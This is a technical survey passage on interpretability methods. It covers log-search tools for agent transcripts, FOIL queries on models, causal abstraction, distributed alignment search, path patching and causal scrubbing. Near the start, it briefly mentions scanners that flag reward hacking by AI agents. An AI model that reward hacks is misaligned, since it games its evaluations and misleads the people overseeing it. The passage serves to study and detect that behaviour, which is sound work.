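Logs of AI agents usually contain messages and tool calls, not activations. Two recent tools for searching these logs combine formal queries with judgements by a language model. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the research lab Transluce that helps users find broken tasks and unexpected behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documents a tool that the lab developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Its basic unit is the *scanner*, a function that takes a transcript, or part of one, and returns a result.

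| | Formal query | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | SQL that filters, groups and averages stored fields, for example to get the average reward for each model | a "Reading step", in which a model evaluates whatever an SQL query returned |
| Inspect Scout | a text pattern, such as "command not found" in the output of a tool | a question and a type of answer, such as "is there any reward hacking?" and yes or no |

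Transluce's *Docent Query Language* describes the SQL part as read-only and limited to one collection of runs at a time. A coding agent now usually writes the SQL, and users can read it to check what the agent searched for.

A formal query matches text exactly, but the matches may not correspond exactly to the events the user wants to find. A search for "command not found" returns the same results every time, but it misses a failed command on Windows, where the error message is worded differently. A language model could recognise both messages, but it can make mistakes, and its answer may change with the wording of the question.

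The two kinds of query can be combined. Docent stores its judge's scores in a table that users can query with SQL. They can then calculate the exact share of runs that the judge flagged for reward hacking, though the judge's verdicts may be wrong. Inspect Scout can require the judge to fill in named fields of given types, which guarantees a yes or no where the user wants one, though the answer may still be wrong. Inspect Scout also lets users check a scanner's accuracy by comparing its results with human labels.

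According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the standard scanner's default settings remove system messages before the judge sees the transcript. If a system message told the agent to take a shortcut, the judge could mistake the agent's obedience for cheating.

### Questions about every possible input

All the queries so far cover inputs that someone has already collected. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces FOIL, a language for questions about every input a model could receive. FOIL applies to models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. In the paper's example, a bank decides on loans using a model with seven features. The fifth is "has kids" and the sixth is "is married". A *partial instance* leaves some features open, and FOIL marks each of these with $\bot$.

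FOIL is ordinary first-order logic ("and", "not", "there is", "for every") with two additions. $\mathrm{Pos}(x)$ means that $x$ is a complete instance and the model accepts it. $y \subseteq x$ means that $x$ agrees with $y$ wherever $y$ has a value. To ask whether the bank would ever lend to a married person without kids, one writes

$$\exists x\,\big(\mathrm{Pos}(x) \wedge (\bot,\bot,\bot,\bot,0,1,\bot) \subseteq x\big).$$

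FOIL can also express whether some of an applicant's features determine the decision regardless of the others. Another query finds bias, defined as two applicants getting different decisions when they differ only in protected features such as age or marital status.

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ complete instances, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. For a decision tree, the loan query is quick to answer. Each path to an "accept" leaf fixes some features, and the answer is yes if at least one such path doesn't contradict "married, no kids". The time depends on the size of the tree, not on the number of possible applicants.

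Other queries and models are harder. Arenas and colleagues distinguish queries that take polynomial time in the size of the model from queries that are NP-hard, for which no polynomial method exists unless P = NP:

| Model | How hard are FOIL queries? |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, and ordered decision diagrams (similar, but branches can merge) | polynomial if the query uses only "there is" or only "for every"; NP-hard for some others |
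| Ordered decision diagrams that test every feature on every path and have limited width | polynomial for every query |
| Perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold | polynomial for "there is" or "for every" queries, even with extra built-in conditions such as "every completion is accepted" |
| Logical formulas in conjunctive normal form | NP-complete even for "does the model accept anyone?" |

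One natural-sounding query that is hard for decision trees is whether the model accepts some applicant of a given kind and would still accept that applicant no matter which single feature were different. With the extra conditions in the perceptron row, additional queries become NP-hard for decision trees but stay easy for perceptrons, even though people often regard decision trees as easy to interpret.

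In practice, typical queries on trees of ordinary size were fast. Arenas and colleagues ran 60 random queries on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features, and none took longer than 2.5 seconds. A bigger limitation is that FOIL can't express some queries. It can't count, for example, so it can't define SHAP scores, a popular measure of how much each feature contributed to a decision. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a successor to FOIL, argues that FOIL can't express some important kinds of explanation even for decision trees.

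### Black-box and white-box queries

Grohe and colleagues extend this approach to neural networks, whose inputs and weights are real numbers. They study feedforward networks with the activation function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ and compare two query languages. The black-box language can use the network's function $F$ but not its weights, and its variables range over all real numbers. The white-box language, an abstract form of SQL, treats the network as a table of neurons and weights. Its variables range over neurons, and it can sum values across them.

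Take a network with one input $x$ and three hidden neurons:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

$F$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, falls back to 0 at $x=2$, and is 0 everywhere else. Suppose that $F$ is a feature that counts as firing above 0.5, and that K is the set of inputs from 0 to 2. The black-box query is

$$\exists x\,\big(0 \le x \le 2 \;\wedge\; F(x) > 0.5\big).$$

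The white-box language has no variable for $x$, only for the three neurons. But $F$ is a straight line except where one of the neurons switches on or off. A neuron $u$ with input weight $w(u)$ and bias $b(u)$ does this at

$$p(u) = -\frac{b(u)}{w(u)},$$

which gives 0, 1 and 2. The highest value of $F$ on an interval must be at one of these bends or at an end of the interval. The white-box query therefore checks whether $F$ is above 0.5 at 0, at 2, or at $p(u)$ for some neuron $u$ whose bend lies between them. It is, because $F(1) = 1$.

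Grohe and colleagues' main theorem is that this kind of translation also works for every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic and has a yes-or-no answer. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, a single white-box query gives the same answer for all such networks, however many neurons they have. They summarise this as "SQL can verify neural networks". Their proof generalises the example by dividing the input space into regions where $F$ is linear and describing each region in terms of neurons. The same technique works for the function that a single hidden neuron computes, so it also covers questions about features.

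The white-box language can do things that the black-box one can't, such as counting the neurons in a layer. It can also find every neuron whose removal changes the output on a given input by less than $\varepsilon$. This query writes zero ablation as a condition on neurons instead of as a stored experiment graph for a single neuron. The white-box language can also express that the integral of $F$ from 0 to 1 is zero, which no black-box query can do, even though this property depends only on the function.

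The white-box language can't even express $F(0)=0$ if the number of layers isn't fixed. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, explains that the language's formulas only capture local properties of the network, and that one can stretch a connection into a long chain of neurons without changing the function. Adding recursion lets the language evaluate a network of any depth, but deciding whether a network's output is ever different from zero is still NP-complete, even with a single input. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed.

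### Does this feature ever fire on an input of kind K?

For the feature $F$, the black-box and white-box queries both give the correct answer, yes. Now suppose someone has logged $F$ on four inputs:

| Input | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $F$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All four inputs belong to K, so the log query is:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM log
WHERE  input BETWEEN 0 AND 2 AND value > 0.5
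```

It returns 0, although the feature fires on every input between 0.5 and 1.5. More data would help, but how much depends on where the data comes from. If 10,000 inputs drawn at random from K never make a feature fire, one can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs. This bound does not apply to inputs chosen to make the feature fire.

| Query | What "yes" guarantees | What "no" guarantees |
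|---|---|---|
| Log | the feature fired on a recorded input of kind K, if the stored values and labels are right | it fired on none of the recorded inputs |
| Function | some input of kind K makes it fire | no input of kind K does |
| Weights | the same as the function query, if the translation fits the network's depth and number of inputs | the same |

Language models make all three harder. K might be "prompts that ask for medical advice", which has no formula. For a log query, people or a language model can label the prompts, but a wrong label can change the answer. A function query needs an exact definition, such as "15-token prompts that contain the token Paris".

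GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{70}$ prompts of 15 tokens, too many to try. A black-box query about whether any prompt makes a feature fire can instead cover all the vectors that the first layer could receive. If none of these vectors makes the feature fire, no prompt does either. But if one does, it may be a vector that no prompt produces.

The white-box theorem doesn't cover transformers, because attention multiplies activations together and the result is no longer piecewise linear. Even a piecewise linear network can have too many linear regions to list. A single ReLU layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the dimensions of an MLP in GPT-2 small, can divide its input space into more than $10^{700}$ regions. Some verifiers can bound a feature's value without listing the regions, as a later section explains.

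Weight queries on large models therefore tend to answer narrower questions. Multiplying a sparse autoencoder feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives the output tokens that the feature directly promotes, without running any prompts. Multiplying its encoder direction by the token embeddings gives the input tokens that would activate it most if the layers in between changed nothing. This list of input tokens can suggest what to look for in a log, but it can't rule any token out, because one near the bottom may still activate the feature after those layers process it.

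## What does causal abstraction say an intervention shows?

The first section gave one program for the patch on head 9.9 and another for the algorithm that GPT-2 small supposedly carries out. Causal abstraction is a theory that connects the two by treating the network and the algorithm as descriptions of the same process. The algorithm is a faithful description if editing the network has the same effect as making the matching edit to the algorithm.

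### A sum in two steps

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a *mechanism*, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model with one variable per neuron. This algorithm for adding three numbers is also a causal model:

$$S = a + b, \qquad O = S + c .$$

Suppose a small network also adds three numbers correctly. Its ordinary outputs don't show whether it computes $S$ along the way. An *interchange intervention* gives a better test. The algorithm runs on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), but with $S$ set to 9, its value on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of the network computes $S$, copying that part's activation from the source run into the base run should also give 12. This is activation patching, with the expected output worked out beforehand from the algorithm.

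The test needs an *alignment*, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a function that translates the neurons' values into the variable's value. Neurons outside these groups stay unassigned. Here are two networks that both add correctly:

| | Hidden neurons | Output | After swapping $h_1$ | After swapping $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $h_1 = a+b$, $h_2 = c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
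| Network B | $h_1 = a$, $h_2 = b+c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

Network A passes if the alignment matches $S$ with $h_1$. Network B also gives 12 when $S$ is matched with $h_2$, but only by coincidence. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the algorithm still gives 12, but Network B gives 13.

One successful swap therefore proves little. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. On random digits from 0 to 9, Network A scores 100%. Network B scores 10% with $h_1$ and 6.7% with $h_2$, although its ordinary accuracy is perfect. A cleverer alignment wouldn't help, because Network B's hidden layer doesn't contain $S$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce the hidden values (1, 5), but $S$ is 3 for the first and 4 for the second.

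### The general definition

Geiger and colleagues generalise this test with two translations. The function $\tau$ turns a state of the low-level model $L$ (the network) into a state of the high-level model $H$ (the algorithm), and $\omega$ turns edits of $L$ into edits of $H$. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every edit $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big),$$

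where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. One can edit and run the network and then translate the result, or translate the edit and then run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state. For Network A with $h_1$ set to 9, they both end with $S = 9$ and $O = 12$.

Under this condition, a variable of the algorithm can still depend on neurons anywhere in the network, including neurons that other variables use. *Constructive abstraction* rules this out by requiring that $\tau$ and $\omega$ come from an alignment that gives each variable a separate group of neurons. Any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping the unassigned neurons, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. For example, merging values could turn the activations of four neurons into a single True or False. *Causal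 and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates such definitions in category theory, which a later section covers.

Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality as their example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that a separate group of four neurons encodes each pair's comparison. With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, so they could check every swap, including the 531,441 that replace both comparisons at once. The network and the algorithm agreed on every swap.

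Nobody can check every swap in a language model, and a perfect match is unlikely. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define *approximate transformation*, which requires choosing how to compare the two states, how often each edit occurs, and how to summarise the comparisons. Without these choices, saying that an algorithm "approximately abstracts" a network has no definite meaning. IIA compares only the outputs, counts each pair as equal or unequal, and takes the average. Taking the largest error instead would measure the worst case.

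The theory must also cover edits that change one direction in a layer and leave the rest alone. Hard interventions, which set variables to constants, and *soft interventions*, which replace a mechanism with another function, can't do this because the new values depend on what the network would have computed. Geiger and colleagues therefore add *interventionals*, which build the new mechanism out of the old one. Steering, for example, turns a mechanism $F$ into $F + v$. Because an interventional can be any change, the definition of exact transformation allows only sets of edits that combine like hard interventions (the intervention algebras of the second section).

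### Patching, mediation, erasure and steering

Several familiar methods become special cases of exact transformation, each with its own high-level model:

| Method | High-level model | Edit to the network | What an exact match would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | an algorithm | copy a variable's neurons from another run | the network computes the variable and uses it as the algorithm does |
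| Causal mediation | input → mediator → output | copy the mediator from another run | the input's whole effect passes through the mediator |
| Concept erasure | an input, an on/off switch and an output | remove a concept from an activation | the network loses a specified ability and no other |
| Steering | whatever the researcher wants to control | add a vector | the vector controls the output as specified |

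Network A illustrates mediation. Changing its input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a *total effect* of 9. Changing only $S$ to its new value of 9 raises the output to 12, an *indirect effect* of 6 through $S$. Changing the input while holding $S$ at 3 raises the output to 9, a *direct effect* of 3. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect because this network is linear. In a nonlinear network, they may not. Since $c$ bypasses $S$, the simple chain in the table is the wrong high-level model for this network. It would be right if only $a$ and $b$ changed.

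Concept erasure supports a weaker conclusion. Its high-level model has a variable for whether the concept has been removed, but none for the concept itself, so a successful experiment can show that the network uses the concept, but not how. The same is true of testing a circuit by ablating everything outside it, and of causal scrubbing, which the next section explains.

Steering can succeed without revealing anything about how the network normally works. A steering vector can change neurons that have the same value on every input, and an interchange intervention on those neurons would do nothing. Geiger and colleagues accept that steering may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. Ordinary steering doesn't strictly fit their definition, because additions don't combine like hard interventions, but setting the activation's coordinate along the vector to a fixed value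 would.

Putting these methods under one definition makes their claims easier to compare, but the term "causal abstraction" alone doesn't indicate how strong a claim is, because a full algorithm and a three-variable model with a switch can both be exact transformations of the same network.

### Learning what to swap

In Network A, a single neuron holds $S$. Real networks usually spread a quantity over many neurons, as a third network does in miniature:

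$$\text{Network C:}\qquad h_1 = a+b+c, \quad h_2 = a+b-c, \quad O = h_1 .$$

The base input gives (6, 0) and the source gives (15, 3). Swapping $h_1$ produces 15 and swapping $h_2$ produces 6, so neither neuron passes. But the hidden layer can also be written as

$$h = S\,(1, 1) + c\,(1, -1),$$

which gives $S$ a direction of its own. Replacing the base's 3 with the source's 9 along that direction gives 9(1, 1) + 3(1, −1) = (12, 6), and the output is 12.

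*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns such directions from data. The researcher writes the algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions the variable should have. For each pair of inputs, DAS then does the following:

1. It records the layer's activations on both inputs, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$.
2. It computes $h' = P h_{\text{source}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{base}}$, where $P$ projects onto the chosen subspace.
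3. It lets the network run on from $h'$ and compares the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.
4. It adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the difference, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The result is the subspace and its IIA on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues report that the method also works on a hierarchical equality network trained in the ordinary way, where the algorithm is not visible in the weights. The pyvene gender experiment in the third section swapped a single trained direction in the same way.

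### Programs that specify only the behaviour

DAS needs an executable algorithm to supply the right output for every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output, not its internal steps. In their method, PSI, the researcher replaces the algorithm with a *semantic program*. This program consists of an *outcome library*, which lists one possible answer for each value of the variable, and a *transport rule*, which gives the expected answer after a swap.

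One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts. The options carry the labels X, C, P and A, and the right answer, brown, is the second option. The variable is the position of the right option. In outline, the program is:

```
library(prompt)      = the prompt's option labels, in order
target(base, source) = reading(source)
```

If the fourth option is correct in the source question, the model should now answer the coconut question with the label of its fourth option, A, whatever labels the source used.

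The *reading* is the probability that the unedited model gives each label, rescaled so that the four add up to 1. A model that gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05 has the reading (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), with 15% of its probability outside the library. The program contains no correct answers and no account of how the model finds them. A rule can also include a condition. For example, swapping a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language.

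PSI then trains a subspace much as DAS does, but towards the target reading. Muratore and Mathis compared the two on MIB, a benchmark for finding causal variables. These are some of the scores at the best layer, as percentages:

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple questions | Gemma-2-2B | 33 | 93 | 92 |
| Position of the right option, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 84 | 92 |
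| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 35 | 46 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 65 | 64 |

The published DAS results used less data and training than PSI. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount, the methods performed about equally. PSI did worse than DAS on RAVEL, a set of questions about facts such as a city's continent, where the model's readings are spread over many answers. No method scored very well on the carry. A semantic program also saves little work there, because its library consists of the sum with the carry and the sum without it, and writing those two numbers requires already having solved the problem.

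On the simple questions, shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score only from 89.94% to 89.87%, so carefully matching the pairs made little difference. Having a large and varied set of source prompts mattered more.

The science questions exposed a problem with using correct answers as training targets. Gemma-2-2B got 79.7% of the 2,241 training questions right. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the model's own readings (PSI) and another on the correct answers, then tested both on new questions. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, swapping the PSI subspace carried over the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the subspace trained on correct answers. An interchange intervention is supposed to reveal the state of the model, but a correct answer describes the task. Any DAS study whose algorithm is always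 right has the same problem wherever the model makes mistakes. The subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark's own metric, which rewards the correct answer (71.45% to 70.03%).

PSI can also steer without a source prompt. The researcher requests a reading, such as "all the probability on the second option", and a trained controller turns it into an edit within the subspace. This worked for 94.8% of new requests about option positions, compared with 81.7% for the same kind of controller in a DAS subspace. For the carry, it worked 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

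A semantic program formalises less of the explanation than an algorithm does. If it succeeds, it shows that a subspace carries the position of the correct option, but not how the model computes which option is correct.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS and PSI look for linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Geiger and colleagues deliberately allow any invertible map from activations to new coordinates, so as not to assume in advance how networks store information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the test empty. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network under interchange interventions:

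1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm one neuron and still leave at least one unused in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem does not apply to Network B, because its hidden layer does not distinguish (1, 2, 3) from (1, 3, 2), which breaks the second assumption. Large models may satisfy that assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely do, if one ignores rounding.

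The proof uses the fact that a single real number can encode an entire input. The map rewrites each activation so that every coordinate identifies the input that produced the activation. Any one coordinate is then enough to compute any variable of any algorithm. After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs, so together they identify the swap. The inverse map sends this combination to an unused activation from which the network happens to produce the algorithm's output. There are always enough unused activations, because there are uncountably many activations and only countably many possible swaps.

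In effect, the map is a lookup table with an entry for every swap, and the table performs all of the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from examples.

They therefore trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with rotations. On hierarchical equality, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third. The non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. These maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing on this yes-or-no task.

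Another experiment used two algorithms for the same logical function:

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q \wedge (p \vee r).$$

The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, a difference that causal abstraction is meant to detect. With rotations, the algorithm on the left fell to about 50% in the later layers, while the one on the right did better. With non-linear maps, both were almost perfect everywhere, so the test could no longer tell them apart.

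To test language models, Sutter and colleagues returned to the indirect object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, the non-linear maps gave perfect scores at every size. The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Scores from rotations followed the model's progress much more closely.

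A model with random weights can't solve the task, so it violates the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover it. Its perfect score depends on the swaps being between different prompts. If a prompt is its own source, the swap changes nothing, so any invertible map gives back the original activation and the model answers as badly as it does without a swap. Adding such swaps to the test would therefore expose a model that can't do the task, but not one that does it with a different algorithm.

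One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first shape and computes the rest in one step, was an exception. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the non-linear map reached over 99% on those same 1,000. The map had apparently been too small to memorise the larger set.

The dilemma is that researchers who allow only rotations may miss information that a network stores another way, but if they allow more powerful maps, they may find an algorithm that exists only in the map. Linear probes raised the same problem years earlier, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Sutter and colleagues say that research on probes never settled the problem.

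### Which maps should count?

One reply is to test the map on content it hasn't seen. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they used separate sets of names for Pythia-410M, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a rotation. This is the best evidence in their paper that the method can still distinguish a real mechanism from an invented one, though it comes from one model size and one task. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of map and how the test inputs differed from the training inputs. A file that stored the result as a formal claim would need to include both.

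Muratore and Mathis ran a similar test by changing the option labels after training. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace still scored 100%. With digits on the base question, the model followed the source less than half the time, even though it answered 95% of such questions correctly. The subspace seems to hold the position of the right option, but with digit labels the model must also rely on something else, which a test with only the original labels would have missed.

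Another reply is to use only linear maps, as Muratore and Mathis do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this choice in language models. At the time, nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly, although there was an example in small recurrent networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch an activation. It notes that more than one alignment can exist between the same two models.

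The restriction could also come from knowledge of the subject. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris) proposes admitting only subspaces that fit known rules of language. For example, if a model represents Turkish vowel harmony, switching that feature on should change a specific internal variable in a predictable way. The poster reports no results. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead requires each concept to depend on its own block of learned coordinates. This keeps the separate groups used in constructive abstraction.

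Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases in which they link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. Rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but adding a general linear map to the rotation made false pathways more likely. In one task, the gender of the subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

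Network C has a problem of this kind. Its output is $h_1$, which adds all three numbers in one step, and $h_2$ has no connection to the output. The swap along (1, 1) still gives the right answer every time, because it uses $h_2$ to calculate how far to move $h_1$. Network C's hidden layer is the same as Network A's apart from a change of axes and scale, so anyone who treats such changes as only differences in description has to accept the algorithm for both networks. One could reasonably object that Network C never computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$, but accepting the algorithm only for Network A would mean giving individual neurons a special status, which would also rule out most of what DAS finds.

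## How is a written hypothesis turned into a test?

In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that matters under the hypothesis and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They can also change everything that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. The hypothesis then only has to list what matters, and a program can work out the changes from the list.

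### Path patching

The list can be a set of paths through the network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain this with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a running total:

$$A = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A) + A .$$

Suppose a researcher thinks that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ adds. Patching the output of $f_0$ can't test this, because that output also reaches the end of the network without passing through $f_1$. The solution is to write out the formula in full and give each $x$ its own label:

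$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Each copy of $x$ now feeds exactly one path, and $x_3$ feeds the path from $f_0$ to $f_1$. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with 1 as the original input and 2 as the replacement:

| What changes | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $3^2 + 3$ | 12 |
| the output of $f_0$, everywhere | $5^2 + 5$ | 30 |
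| only $x_3$ | $5^2 + 3$ | 28 |

If $f_1$ ignored $f_0$, the last output would be 12, so the hypothesis is false.

The original version of path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on the Name Movers, tests the paths from one head to chosen receivers. It patches the head, freezes all other heads, and records what the receivers compute. It then inserts those values into a normal run. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths. In their version, all unimportant paths take their values from the same second input, so each test needs only two inputs.

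The score compares the original output $G(x_r)$ with $G_H(x_r, x_c)$, the output after the unimportant paths have switched from input $x_r$ to input $x_c$:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)} .$$

Here $\delta$ measures the difference, such as the absolute difference in *loss*, which is the model's penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and the hypothesis that no path matters scores 0%.

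Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test a well-known explanation of *induction*, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence as before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 expects "athan". In the usual account, a *previous-token head* in an early layer records at each position which token came before it. An *induction head* in a later layer then looks for a position that followed an earlier "N" and copies the token there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the account on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and added paths where it fell short:

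| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 28.2% |
| The induction heads can also read the relevant tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| They can also match on the last three tokens, not just one | 55.2% |
| One of them can also copy earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur | 73.5% |

For the last addition, the researchers looked at which words the patched model predicted worse. These were often words that had appeared before, such as "Newport", even where induction didn't apply.

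A high score shows that the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour, but other paths may also be involved. If five identical components decide the output by majority vote, any three of them explain it perfectly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of whether a circuit is minimal, but in this example the minimal circuit leaves out two of the five components.

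### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information travels, but not what it is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety lab, lets a hypothesis also specify what each part computes. A hypothesis consists of three things:

- the *model graph* $G$, which is the network's computation
- the *interpretation graph* $I$, which is the computation that supposedly explains it
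- a *correspondence* $c$, which assigns each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

Nodes of $G$ that have no counterpart in $I$ are unimportant under the hypothesis, and their activations can come from any input. An important node can take its activation from another input only if both inputs give the same value at the matching node of $I$. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run, starting from the output and working backwards:

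```
scrub(node, x):
    if node is an input: return its value in x
    r = a random input
    for each part P that feeds node in the model:
        if P matters to node under the hypothesis:
            y = a random input that agrees with x on what P represents
            value[P] = scrub(P, y)
        else:
            value[P] = the value of P on r
    return node computed from these values
```

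The program repeats this for many random inputs $x$ and averages the model's performance. If the hypothesis is true, performance shouldn't change.

Here is a small case, adapted from Redwood Research's own example. A model receives three random numbers from 0 to 7 and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. Under the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the two with "or". Node C is unimportant. For the input (5, 2, 7), scrubbing at D goes like this:

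1. For A, the program draws an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (7, 0, 1). A receives the 7, but its other two numbers come from another random input.
2. For B, it draws an input whose second number is also 3 or less.
3. C takes its value from any input.
4. D computes the answer from these three values.

If the hypothesis is correct, D still answers yes, and the scrubbed model gets every input right. Now suppose a researcher proposes that only the second number matters. When that number is above 3, the scrubbed model is still right. For the other half of the inputs, A's value comes from a random input, so the answer is right only half the time. Overall accuracy falls to 75%. Comparing the model's answers with shuffled labels would give 62.5%, so this hypothesis recovers

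$$\frac{75 - 62.5}{100 - 62.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the model's performance.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that the string starts with an opening one. The third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Two additional claims described how these heads get their information:

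| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The three heads, plus details of the first two | 88% |
| The three heads, plus details of the third | 84% |
| The three heads, plus all the details | 72% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because each added detail allowed more swaps. The full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run, so small errors could build up.

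The usual account of induction recovered 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help. Letting the heads match on three tokens, along with other changes like those in the path patching study, raised this to 86%. The two studies used different data and scores, so the 86% can't be compared directly with the 73.5% from path patching. In both studies, the widely accepted explanation accounted for only about a third of the behaviour.

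### False hypotheses that pass

If node A in the earlier model with three numbers actually checks whether the first number is above 4, the hypothesis that it checks for numbers above 3 is false. The model then answers wrongly whenever the first number is exactly 4 and the second is 3 or less, so its accuracy is 93.75%. Causal scrubbing swaps the numbers 4 to 7 for one another, which spreads the mistakes over four times as many inputs, but each of these inputs now goes wrong a quarter of the time. Accuracy is still 93.75%, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the model's performance.

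Comparing the two versions input by input would reveal the problem, since on 9.4% of inputs one is right and the other wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take absolute differences for this reason. In one of their texts, the model saw "Newport Folk" and later expected "Folk" after "Newport", but the actual word was "Jazz", so disrupting induction improved the prediction. In a simple average, this improvement would cancel out a worse prediction elsewhere.

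Other false hypotheses pass because the swaps don't depend on everything in the hypothesis. Redwood Research point out that the method only tests which inputs count as equivalent. If a researcher wrongly describes node A as checking for numbers of 3 or less, the inputs still fall into the same two groups, so the swaps are the same. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

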